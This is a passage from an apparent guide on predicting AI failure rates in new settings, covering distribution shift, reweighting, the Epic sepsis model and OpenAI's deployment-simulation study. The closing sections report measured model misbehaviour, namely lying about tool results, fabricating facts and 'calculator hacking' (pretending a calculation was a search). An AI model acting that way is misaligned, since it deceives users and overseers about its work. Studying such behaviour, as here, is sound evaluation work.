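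Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, tested majority voting among GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a small Qwen model in a system that reads official web pages and lists a chemical's hazard warnings. They ran each of nine chemicals ten times. On the seven chemicals with more than one warning, GPT-5-mini never failed, Gemini failed on 7 of 69 runs and Qwen on 30 of 70. The majority vote failed on 1 of 70. Voting therefore avoided most of the weaker models' failures, but did no better than GPT-5-mini alone.

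The study is too small to show how often the models share failures. Gemini and Qwen never failed on the same run, although about three shared failures would be expected if they failed independently. But all of Gemini's failures came from one chemical, and Qwen's came from three others. With seven chemicals, there was a 4 in 7 chance that the models would fail on different chemicals even if their failures were unrelated.

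The voting procedure can fail too. The only wrong vote occurred after a server error removed Gemini's answer. The two remaining models then had to agree, and one had left out a warning. Write $v$ for the probability that the voting procedure itself fails, and $\Phi$ for the probability that at least two models do. The whole system fails with probability

$$v+(1-v)\,\Phi ,$$

so adding models can never bring the failure rate below $v$. Tunctürk and colleagues calculated that if $v$ were 5%, voting would lose most of its advantage over Gemini, the middle model.

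They recommend comparing a combined system with its best single model, since a company that decides against voting would presumably use that one. The billing company could put the same 500 tax questions to all three models and to the voting system, with one model offline for some runs. Counting the questions that at least two models get wrong would show how many failures the models share, without assuming that they fail independently.

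## Carrying test results over to a different setting

The billing company has tested its assistant on 2,000 household tasks and now wants to offer it to businesses. Recalculating the failure rate with the business mix of requests gives 8.7%, but this is correct only if each kind of request is equally hard for both groups. Suppose business disputes over charges are harder than household ones because they depend on each customer's contract instead of the company's standard policy, and the assistant fails on 10% of them rather than 6%. The true failure rate for businesses is then 0.3% + 4% + 6%, or 10.3%.

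### Input, label and concept shift

Here $x$ is an input, meaning everything the assistant receives with a request, and $y$ is the right answer. Researchers call the old setting the source and the new one the target. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) defines input shift and label shift as in the table below. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the usual definition of concept shift.

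| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Billing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input shift | $P(x)$ | $P(y\mid x)$ | Businesses ask about tax more often, but the tax rules are the same |
| Label shift | $P(y)$ | $P(x\mid y)$ | A software bug makes overcharging more common, but overcharged customers write the same messages as before |
| Concept shift | $P(y\mid x)$ | Possibly $P(x)$ | "Can I still dispute this charge?" has a 60-day limit for households and a 30-day limit for a business |

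Label shift also changes the probability that a given input has a particular label. Suppose an older program approves a refund whenever a customer writes that she was charged twice. Of the customers the company overcharged, 60% write this, and so do 10% of the others. If 20% of disputes are justified, 20% of messages mention a double charge, and 60% of those come from overcharged customers. If a bug raises the share of justified disputes to 60%, 40% of messages mention a double charge, and 90% of those come from overcharged customers.

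Whether a change is a concept shift depends on what the assistant receives. If it receives the customer's contract along with the question, the household's input and the business's input are different, and the right answer to each has not changed. If it receives only the question, the same input has one right answer for the household and another for the business. Changes in language can also cause concept shift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a negative word that becomes slang for something good.

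### Splitting a change in the failure rate

Businesses have a failure rate 8.02 points higher than households. With $S$ for households and $T$ for businesses, the company can split this difference into two parts:

$$F_T-F_S=\sum_k(\pi^T_k-\pi^S_k)\,f^S_k+\sum_k\pi^T_k\,(f^T_k-f^S_k).$$

The first sum is the effect of the changed mix of requests, calculated at household failure rates. Fewer balance questions lower the overall failure rate by 0.5 percentage points, while more disputes raise it by 1.32 and more tax questions by 5.6, for a net increase of 6.42 points. The second sum is the effect of changed performance within each kind of request. Only disputes contribute to it. They make up 40% of business tasks, and the assistant's failure rate on them is 4 points higher than in the household setting, which adds 1.6 points.

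The split depends partly on the order of the steps, which is a convention. If the company first raised the failure rate on disputes and then changed the mix, it would attribute 0.72 points to performance and 7.3 to the mix. Under the formula above, performance accounts for 0.88 points more. Those points arise only because businesses bring both more disputes and harder ones. A company that compares several groups of customers should use the same order for all of them.

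The company can reduce the 6.42 points by sending tax questions to a clerk, and the 1.6 points by giving the assistant better access to contracts. It can calculate the 6.42 before grading any business replies, because that figure depends only on household failure rates and the business mix.

### Importance weighting

Statisticians call the general method importance weighting. Write $f(x)$ for the chance that the assistant fails on input $x$. Multiplying and dividing by $P_S(x)$ turns an average over the new setting into an average over the old one:

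$$F_T=\sum_x P_T(x)\,f(x)=\sum_x P_S(x)\,w(x)\,f(x),\qquad w(x)=\frac{P_T(x)}{P_S(x)} .$$

The company can therefore take its household tests, multiply each outcome by the weight $w$, and average. The weight is 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, for a balance question, 2.22 for a dispute and 15 for a tax question. The household tests contained 16 failures on balance questions, 22 on disputes and 8 on tax. After weighting, these count as 6, 49 and 120 failures, and dividing the total by 2,000 gives a weighted failure rate of about 8.7%.

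This calculation is valid under two conditions. The first is overlap: every input that occurs in the new setting must also occur in the old one. Otherwise $P_S(x)$ is zero and the weight is undefined. If 5% of business tasks concerned bulk invoices, which households never receive, the tests would not measure the failure rate on that 5%. Even if the other 95% of tasks failed at exactly 8.7%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 8.3% to 13.3%.

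The other condition is that the service and the right answers stay the same, so that $f(x)$ has the same value in both settings. Disputes break this condition in the billing example, and the weighted estimate misses the 1.6 points. Treating contract disputes as a separate kind of request would not help, because the household tests contain none from which to estimate a rate.

Weighting also wastes information, since a few tests dominate the result. One more failed tax question among the household tests would have raised the business estimate by 0.75 points. If every outcome had the same variance $\sigma^2$, the weighted average would have a variance of $\sigma^2\sum w^2/(\sum w)^2$. An unweighted average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ tests has a variance of $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$, so the two are equally precise when

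$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} .$$

This is the effective sample size, which is about 364 for the 2,000 household tests. That figure overstates the estimate's precision here, because tax questions have both the largest weights and the most variable outcomes. The estimate's standard error is 2.0 points, the same as the company would get from about 206 randomly chosen business tasks.

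The 95% interval therefore runs from about 4.8% to 12.6%, which happens to include the true value of 10.3%. Increasing the number of household tests to 200,000 would shrink the interval to 8.3%–9.1%, which excludes the true value.

The company can calculate these weights because it sorts requests into three kinds. With free text, hardly any message occurs twice, so the company can't compare how often each one occurs in the two settings. It can instead train a classifier to tell household messages from business ones, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives a message an 80% chance of coming from a business, the weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4. But the classifier may rely on features that have nothing to do with failure, such as a company name in the signature. Almost every household message would then get a tiny weight, and the effective sample size would collapse needlessly. The assessor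 should give the classifier only features that could affect how hard a request is.

### Why unlabeled data are not enough

When businesses try out the assistant, the company will collect thousands of messages and replies. Grading them requires someone to read the contracts, so the company would like to estimate the failure rate from ungraded, or unlabeled, data.

Garg and colleagues proved that a model's accuracy in a new setting can't be estimated from unlabeled inputs without assumptions about the shift. Even someone who knew everything about the old setting and the exact distribution of inputs in the new one could work out an arbitrary model's accuracy there only if these facts and the assumptions together determined the right answers. For example, business contracts might all allow 60 days for a dispute, or they might all allow 30. If customers write the same messages in both cases and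 the assistant can't see the contracts, it gives the same replies. Any method that uses only the messages and replies must then give the same accuracy estimate for both cases, even though the assistant is wrong more often in one of them.

Assumptions that sound similar can also lead to different estimates. Garg and colleagues show this with an example in which the same data fit both input shift and label shift. The same problem can arise with the refund program, which originally failed on 16% of disputes. Half of those failures were refunds to customers who weren't overcharged, and half were refusals to customers who were. The company then sees the share of messages that mention a double charge rise from 20% to 40%. If it assumes input shift, it weights the tests by message and estimates a failure rate of 22%. If it assumes label shift, it infers that 60% of disputes are now justified, weights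 the tests by right answer and estimates 28%. It can't tell from the ungraded messages which estimate to believe.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar result for systems that give a list of possible answers instead of one. When inputs and right answers can both shift without restriction, no method can use unlabeled data alone to guarantee that the lists contain the right answer at a stated rate. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) shows, however, that accuracy can be estimated if only the labels and a few features change. The company would still need some reason to believe that only a few features had changed.

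### Confidence and agreement between models

Many estimators use the model's confidence. The simplest takes the average confidence over the new inputs as the estimated accuracy, which assumes that the model is calibrated in the new setting. Garg and colleagues point out that models calibrated in one setting rarely stay calibrated in another.

Their own method, average thresholded confidence, makes a weaker assumption. The assistant fails on 2.28% of household tasks, so the company finds the confidence level below which 2.28% of household replies fall. If that level is 70% and 8% of business replies fall below it, the company estimates a failure rate of 8% for business tasks. The number of low-confidence replies has to match the number of wrong replies in both settings, but they don't have to be the same replies. In tests on image and text classifiers, the method was two to four times as accurate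 as earlier ones. It would not detect the problem with business disputes if the assistant confidently applied the standard 60-day limit to a contract that allows only 30 days.

Other estimators compare the answers of several models. If two assistants each fail independently on 10% of disputes and never give the same wrong answer, they disagree on 19% of disputes, and the 10% can be calculated from the 19%. But if they always give the same wrong answers, they never disagree, and the estimated failure rate is zero. Language models tend to fail together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measured how often pairs of models failed on the same questions beyond what chance would produce. Its score averaged 0.167 for the pairs that seemed most alike in how they generate text and 0.086 for the least alike, so choosing dissimilar models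 reduced the problem by about half.

Yu and colleagues compared ten label-free estimators on 29 shifted datasets, all but two of them image datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they checked whether each estimator ranked the models correctly by accuracy. Nine of the ten estimators did well on small images with artificial noise, blur and similar corruptions. None did well on photos of wildlife from new camera locations, and at most one did well on each of three datasets that tested a single difficult subgroup.

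The assumptions explain much of this pattern. Nine estimators also did well on a dataset in which mainly the picture backgrounds changed, and Yu and colleagues suggest this is because the shift was mostly an input shift. Blond men were one of the difficult subgroups. Models had learned from their training data to associate blond hair with women, so they labeled these men "not blond" with high confidence, which made confidence-based estimates inaccurate.

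An estimator that compares a model's predicted labels with the mix of labels in the old data did even worse. On a subgroup containing only waterbirds photographed on land, it ranked models almost exactly backwards, with a correlation of −0.96. A more accurate model labeled more of them as waterbirds, which moved its predictions further from the old mix and probably lowered its estimated accuracy.

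A good ranking helps someone choose between models, but the billing company has one assistant and wants to know its failure rate. An estimator could rank ten assistants perfectly and still estimate every failure rate at half its true value. Label-free estimates are more useful for deciding when to check. If the assistant's confidence drops among businesses, the company has a reason to grade some replies, but steady confidence is not evidence that the contracts allow 60 days.

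### Accuracy on the line

In 2021 there seemed to be a simple relation between accuracy in old and new settings. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, mostly to classify images, and tested them on data like their training data and on shifted data. On many pairs of datasets, the results lay almost exactly on a line

$$\Phi^{-1}(A_T)=a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_S)+b ,$$

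where $A_S$ and $A_T$ are a model's accuracy in the old and new settings. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where accuracy has little room to change. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is −0.5, for example, a model with 90% accuracy in the old setting has 78% in the new one, and a model with 95% has 87%. The relation held for old and new types of model, large and small training sets, and long and short training.

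This made accuracy in the old setting look like a good guide to accuracy in the new one. But drawing the line requires graded results from the new setting for other models. The agreement-based method that Yu and colleagues tested avoids the need for those results by drawing a line through the rates at which pairs of models agree, on the assumption that accuracy follows the same line.

Miller and colleagues themselves reported exceptions to this relation. They tested models that look for tumors in tissue samples on samples from a new hospital, which stained and scanned its slides differently. Models that were 95% accurate at the original hospitals ranged from about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* later showed that the relation can reverse, with models that do better in the old setting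 doing worse in the new one. It attributes the lack of such cases in earlier work to how researchers chose the models they compared. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) produced a reversal by mislabeling some of the training data, which also contained misleading features. The reversal appeared when models fitted the wrong labels, and it disappeared when the researchers stopped training early.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found that models with higher accuracy in one setting can have higher average accuracy in another but lower accuracy on a subset of its data. They trained 1,800 models to tell whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality and tested them on 71,433 images from a hospital system absent from the training data. The correlation between the models' accuracy in the original setting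 and in the new one was 0.86 over all the new images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. Models that were more accurate overall did worse on patients with an enlarged area around the heart or with conditions of the lining of the lungs.

One model can have higher overall accuracy than another on the new images and still be less accurate on most of them. Suppose model A is 80% accurate on three quarters of the images and 60% accurate on the rest, while model B is 78% accurate on the larger group and 80% accurate on the rest. B has the higher overall accuracy, 78.5% against 75%, but A is the better choice for anyone whose patients resemble the larger group.

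Salaudeen and colleagues found their subsets by searching for images that produced a negative correlation, so the size of these subsets doesn't show how often an ordinary user would encounter a reversal. The reversals also appeared in models that the researchers had left out of the search, so the search did not simply fit noise in the models' results. Randomly chosen subsets kept the positive correlation, and subsets of the hardest images had almost none.

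Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many benchmarks make the relation between accuracy in the original setting and accuracy in a new one look more dependable than it is. A model that relies on a shortcut fails only when the shortcut stops working, and most of the leading datasets don't include such a change. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural events that do break shortcuts, such as a pandemic.

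The 2026 results, measured by AUROC, are mixed. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. *STAMP* (2026) compared 44 types of medical image model trained on one collection of chest X-rays. Their AUROCs on that collection had a correlation of about 0.8 with their AUROCs on three other collections, but only 0.45 on a fourth, where the categories didn't match well.

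*Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift* (2026) found that how well a ranking of models carries over to a new setting can depend on the task, even with the same kind of images. When models predicted radiologists' ratings of how suspicious a mammogram looked, their rankings in the old and new settings had a correlation of 0.89, although AUROC fell by 0.092 on average. When they predicted cancer, average AUROC rose slightly, but the correlation was only 0.61. The old ranking would therefore have been less useful for choosing a model to predict cancer than for choosing one to predict suspicion ratings.

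*Robustness in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, describes the relation between a language model's accuracy in the old setting and in the new one as straight, bent or V-shaped, depending on the model's size, its training and the task. An assessor can use accuracy in the old setting to shortlist models, but needs results from the new setting to choose between them or to state a failure rate.

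### A sepsis model in new hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive it if treatment starts early. Epic, a US medical records software company, offers hospitals a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, based on studies at three sites. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

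In June 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, reported that the model ranked patients correctly 63% of the time (an AUROC of 0.63). *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier figures for admitted patients. The model identified 33% of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were for patients who had it.

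The two tests differed in evaluation method as well as hospital. The Michigan researchers excluded scores the model produced after a clinician had intervened, since a warning is easy to get right and of little use once treatment has begun. They also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of them said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. The drop from about 0.8 to 0.63 therefore reflects changes in both the hospital and the evaluation method. Applying Michigan's method at Epic's three original sites would have separated the two effects.

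Later studies show that the setting by itself matters a great deal. The meta-analysis combined three studies with 922,754 patients or stays and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Chance would not explain almost all the variation between its results (99.7%). *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range across earlier studies from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, equal to Epic's best figure. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

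The share of false alerts can also differ between hospitals even if AUROC stays the same. Suppose a model flags 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of the others. If 10% of patients have sepsis, 47% of alerts are correct, but if 2% have it, only 14% of alerts are correct. Such a change in the rate of sepsis is a label shift. A hospital that knows its own rate can calculate the effect in advance, provided that septic patients' data look the same everywhere.

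Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version used the same formula at every hospital, whereas the second is trained on each hospital's own data and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92. These results are much better than the first version's, but performance still varied widely between institutions and many alerts were false. The study advises each hospital to run its own validation. The design also supports this advice, because a test at one hospital evaluates a different trained model from the one used at another.

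Some models do carry over well. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke Health, on 205,005 visits to emergency departments in a different health system and found AUROCs of 0.906 to 0.960. Duke could not have known this from its own data, so the model had to be tested in the new setting.

### Language models in a new language or format

Language models might be less sensitive to a change of setting because they are trained on text from many countries and professions. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) measured how a model's accuracy changed from one version of a task to another. It also measured how well the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones in the new version, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

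| Task | Change | Accuracy before and after | Usefulness of confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding who receives something in a sentence | New language | 98% → 83% | 0.71 |
| Finding who receives something in a sentence | Reworded sentences | 98% → 71% | 0.60 |
| Recalling facts about people and places | New language | 90% → 86% | 0.91 |
| Judging prices | New currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.54 |
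| Judging prices | Typos | 96% → 80% | 0.77 |

Changing the language lowered scores by 15 points on one task and 4 on another, so these results don't support a general figure for its effect. On the sentence task, rewording lowered scores more than translation did. These are simple tasks, and stronger models would probably lose less on them, but the confidence results are a reason for caution about using confidence to catch errors. A billing company that moved into a country with a different currency format might see only a small drop in accuracy, while its rule for sending low-confidence replies to a clerk stopped working.

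A company could train a separate program to predict which questions a model will get wrong. *No Answer Needed* (2025) compared a predictor that used only the meaning of the question with one that used the model's internal activity while reading the question. The first was slightly better on questions like those it was trained on but got much worse on new datasets, probably because it had learned which topics were difficult in the training data. The predictor that used internal activity carried over better, but it requires access to the model's internals, which developers of closed models don't usually provide.

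### Why robustness to every change is the wrong aim

Developers may try to prevent failures in a new setting by building a model that ignores whatever differs between settings. Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues (2023) argue in *Contextual Reliability* that this can make the model worse. A self-driving car should usually ignore the speed of the car in the next lane, because that driver may be running a red light or slowing down to turn. At a crosswalk, however, the other car's braking may be the only sign of a hidden pedestrian, so a self-driving car that always ignored it would be dangerous there.

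Ghosal and colleagues therefore want developers to minimize the error in the worst combination of context $c$ and group of cases $k$,

$$\max_{k,\,c}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{k,c}}\bigl[\ell(f(x),y)\bigr],$$

where $\ell$ measures how bad an output is. Developers who ignore context may do well in the common contexts and badly in the rare ones. In the method Ghosal and colleagues propose, people mark which features matter in a small part of the training data. One model learns to predict the relevant features for each new case, and a second learns to ignore the rest. This improved on other methods by about 15% in simulated control tasks, 6% in image classification and 5% on real driving data.

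As with the neighboring car, whether a contract term should affect the billing assistant's answer depends on the setting. An evaluator might add a clause about a 30-day limit to the documents and check whether the answer changes. It should stay the same for a household, whose rights come from the standard policy, but change for a business with that clause in its contract. A robustness score that counted every change as a fault would penalize the assistant for correct answers to such businesses.

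One could object that a single rule covers both groups: follow the contract if the customer has one. The assistant should then be robust as long as it knows which kind of customer it is serving. Ghosal and colleagues can accept this, since their best possible model is also a single model that works out the context first. They argue against using a fixed list of features to use or ignore, and against expecting a model to learn to recognize contexts without help. Today's language models use context better than the models they studied, but an assistant still has to be given the contract.

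*The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that researchers do not use "spurious" with one fixed meaning. They often call a correlation spurious because it fails in other data, so the label depends on which other data they care about. Grote and colleagues describe a definition of robustness that makes this kind of dependence explicit. Under it, a model is robust if its accuracy falls by no more than a stated amount across a stated range of changes. The acceptable loss depends on how serious errors would be.

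Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*, built an AI agent that asks where a hospital plans to use an image model and then simulates changes that could occur there. For a skin cancer model that rural clinics would use with smartphone photos, the agent tested changes in lighting, zoom and image compression. Modest changes in brightness reduced the share of melanomas the model detected from 59% to 47%. The model also did worse on real photos from other sources, as the agent had predicted. This method can show which changes matter, but not how often each occurs. One way to estimate that is to simulate users from records of real conversations.

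### When to reuse, reweight or retest

The company's choice depends mainly on what has changed. The table applies only if the old tests were sound and recent, since a service's behavior can also change after release.

| What the company finds | What it should do |
|---|---|
| The service, the standard, the mix of tasks and the right answers are all much the same | Reuse the old figure |
| Only the mix differs, and the old tests include plenty of every kind of task | Reweight the old tests |
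| One or two kinds of task may have different right answers or be harder | Grade a small random sample of those kinds from the new setting |
| The service or standard has changed, many tasks are of a new kind, or most kinds are in doubt | Retest in the new setting |

Most of the information for this choice takes little work to gather. The company can sort a few hundred business requests by kind without grading any replies, then calculate the weights and effective sample size before running a test. It should also ask someone who knows the contracts to read a few dozen business requests and look for any whose right answer depends on something household requests don't involve. This person could find the problem with disputes in an afternoon, whereas statistics from ungraded messages may miss it.

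If it is unclear whether a result carries over, the company shouldn't assume that it does. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) argue in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that an institution making important decisions about people has to justify applying its evidence to each new population and setting. They add that when the evidence supports only a range of values, the institution should ask whether its action would be justified throughout that range. If the assistant might fail on anywhere from 6% to 15% of business disputes, the overall rate is between 8.7% and 12.3%. Even the lower figure is far above the business threshold of 2%, so the company can decide, without grading anything, not to offer the full service.

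A small sample of business tasks helps a lot if the company wants a failure rate to publish. Suppose it grades 100 business disputes and 100 business tax questions, finds 10 and 20 failures, and reuses the 1% failure rate from its 1,600 household balance questions. The estimated business failure rate is 10.3%, with a standard error of 1.7 points. Grading 200 business tasks at random would give a standard error of 2.1 points. Reweighting the household tests gives a standard error of 2.0 points, but the estimate is centered on the wrong rate. The 100 disputes wouldn't prove that businesses' disputes are harder, because their 95% interval of 5% to 18% includes the household rate of 6%. Proving that would take more than 300 business disputes, even if the company knew the household rate exactly.

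Balance questions are the only kind the company might offer to businesses, so it should pay for the full test of about 1,000 balance questions from businesses. The household tests showed with 95% confidence that the failure rate for households is below 1.5%, which would meet the 2% threshold if it carried over. But a business may have several accounts under one name. If this raised the failure rate to 2.5%, the average gain of €2.00 per question would become a loss of €1.00. A sample of 100 would be too small to distinguish between these cases.

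## Predicting failure rates before release from real conversations

So far only the assistant's users have changed. The company may also replace the language model behind the assistant. Household customers will probably ask much the same things next month, but nobody knows how often the new model will fail. The company could release it and count the failures, but those failures would affect customers.

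OpenAI's alternative, which it calls deployment simulation, is to replay old conversations with the new model before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tests the method on OpenAI's GPT-5 series.

### How the replay works

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and deletes the rest. Williams and colleagues call the part that remains the prefix.
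2. The new model writes the next reply to each prefix, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated auditor searches the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. The developer fixes the grading instructions for each kind of misbehavior. A language model grades the replies, and the developer records the resulting rates as its prediction.
5. After release, the same grader applies the same instructions to the new model's real replies.

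The replay covers one reply, so the user never reacts to what the new model wrote. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns didn't improve the estimates much.

If the measured failure rates before and after release match, the replay was realistic, but the grader may still be wrong. A grader that missed half of all failures both times would make both measured rates half the true rate.

### What the study measured

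The study tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the others concern deception, such as lying about what a tool returned. None measures whether answers are correct. For example, "Fabricated facts" covers only statements that the model presents as true even though its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before replying) indicates otherwise. If the billing assistant misread a tax rule and gave a wrong answer that matched its reasoning, this grader wouldn't flag it.

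Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, around 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of three earlier models. They made the predictions for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered predictions on March 6, before its release. They then improved the replay software and registered new predictions on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They later corrected two errors in the figures they were comparing against, and both corrections made their method look worse.

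### How good the predictions were

Across 60 combinations of model and type of misbehavior, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the actual rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical prediction would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

The table shows five of the 20 predictions for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

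| Kind of misbehavior | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The correlation overstates how well the replay predicts failure rates, because some kinds of misbehavior are a hundred times as common as others in every model. Across GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue.

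Williams and colleagues therefore compared the replay with two simpler methods. One was OpenAI's existing test, which uses hard prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The test covers nine kinds of harmful content, giving 27 cases across three model changes. In 13 of these cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the hard prompts did so in seven (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, which none of the models produced in that test, so there was no change from which to predict a direction. Over all 27 cases, including the small changes, the replay was right in 20 and the hard prompts in 16.

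The other method assumed that failure rates would not change. The replay was more accurate for 11 of GPT-5.4's 20 categories but had no advantage on average (p = 0.66). It was more accurate for eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the other nine. Grouping categories by size of change favors the replay, because the first group contains the cases where assuming no change is badly wrong, and a developer can't know before release which categories those will be.

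A developer would have to rely on the predicted changes. For eight categories, the predicted rate for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and the real rate moved in the predicted direction in five of them. Harassment was one of the other three. The replay with GPT-5.4 gave a rate of 36.5 per 100,000, against GPT-5.2's real rate of 56. But replaying GPT-5.2 on its own conversations gave only 37.6, so most of the apparent improvement came from the replay itself. Williams and colleagues avoided this error in their test of direction by comparing one replay with another.

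The worst prediction was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had done a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The automated auditor would still have found the behavior in a replay before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. It was the only new kind of misaligned behavior the team knew of in these releases, so there is little evidence about how many others the auditor would catch. OpenAI doesn't expect the replay to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

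### Where the errors came from

A prediction can be wrong because users' conversations changed after the release, or because the replay environment differed from the real product. Write $r(\text{new}\to\text{old})$ for the rate when the new model replies to conversations from the old model's time, $r(\text{new}\to\text{new})$ for the rate when it replays conversations from its own time, and $r(\text{new})$ for its real rate. Then

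$$\frac{r(\text{new}\to\text{old})}{r(\text{new})}=\frac{r(\text{new}\to\text{old})}{r(\text{new}\to\text{new})}\times\frac{r(\text{new}\to\text{new})}{r(\text{new})} .$$

The first factor on the right is the prefix error, which comes from the changed conversations. The second is the environment error, since the model and the conversations are the same and only the surroundings differ. If one error doubles the estimate and the other halves it, they cancel and the prediction looks perfect.

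For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Changed conversations therefore account for at most a factor of 2.5 in the 21-fold error on calculator hacking, and the environment accounts for the remaining factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from the real product's, a problem they have since fixed. Tools are harder to reproduce because web pages and files change after the original conversation.

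The billing company would have this problem too. If a customer asked for her balance on March 3, the replay has to show the assistant her account as it stood that day. Before a release, the company can check its environment by replaying the old assistant on the conversations that assistant handled. If the real failure rate was 2.28% and the replay gives 3.4%, the environment is inflating failures by about half.

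Using recent conversations instead of a long history may also reduce the prefix error, because rates of misbehavior often varied more while a single model was deployed than between successive models. This comparison is uncertain because OpenAI also changed system prompts during those periods.

For coding agents, which may call tools hundreds of times in one task, OpenAI uses a second language model to simulate the tools. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI's own staff. They showed a judge model a real run and a simulated one and asked which was real. At first, the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator could consult the original run, a copy of the code from the date of that run, records of other tool calls and read-only network services.

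### Whose conversations the replay covers

The main results cover only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, OpenAI's employees, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding product Codex, and everyone who uses the models through the API, the interface for other companies' software. A billing assistant built on GPT-5.4 would use the API, so the study didn't predict its rate of misbehavior, let alone its rate of wrong answers.

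A replay may also leave out part of the service. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimates that 0.056% of the model's replies might break the harassment policy, but this figure excludes the effect of the service's other safeguards, so OpenAI expects the rate in the real product to be lower.

Outside researchers can't see private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried predicting failure rates from 100,000 conversations in WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors had agreed to publication in return for free use of older OpenAI models. Predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private conversations. The WildChat predictions correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

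Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found much larger errors, by a factor of about 37, for six kinds of misbehavior involving tools and longer tasks. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used have at most two user messages, so they include little of this kind of work. An outside auditor could use WildChat to compare chatbots, but would need different data for agents.

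### From misbehavior to wrong answers

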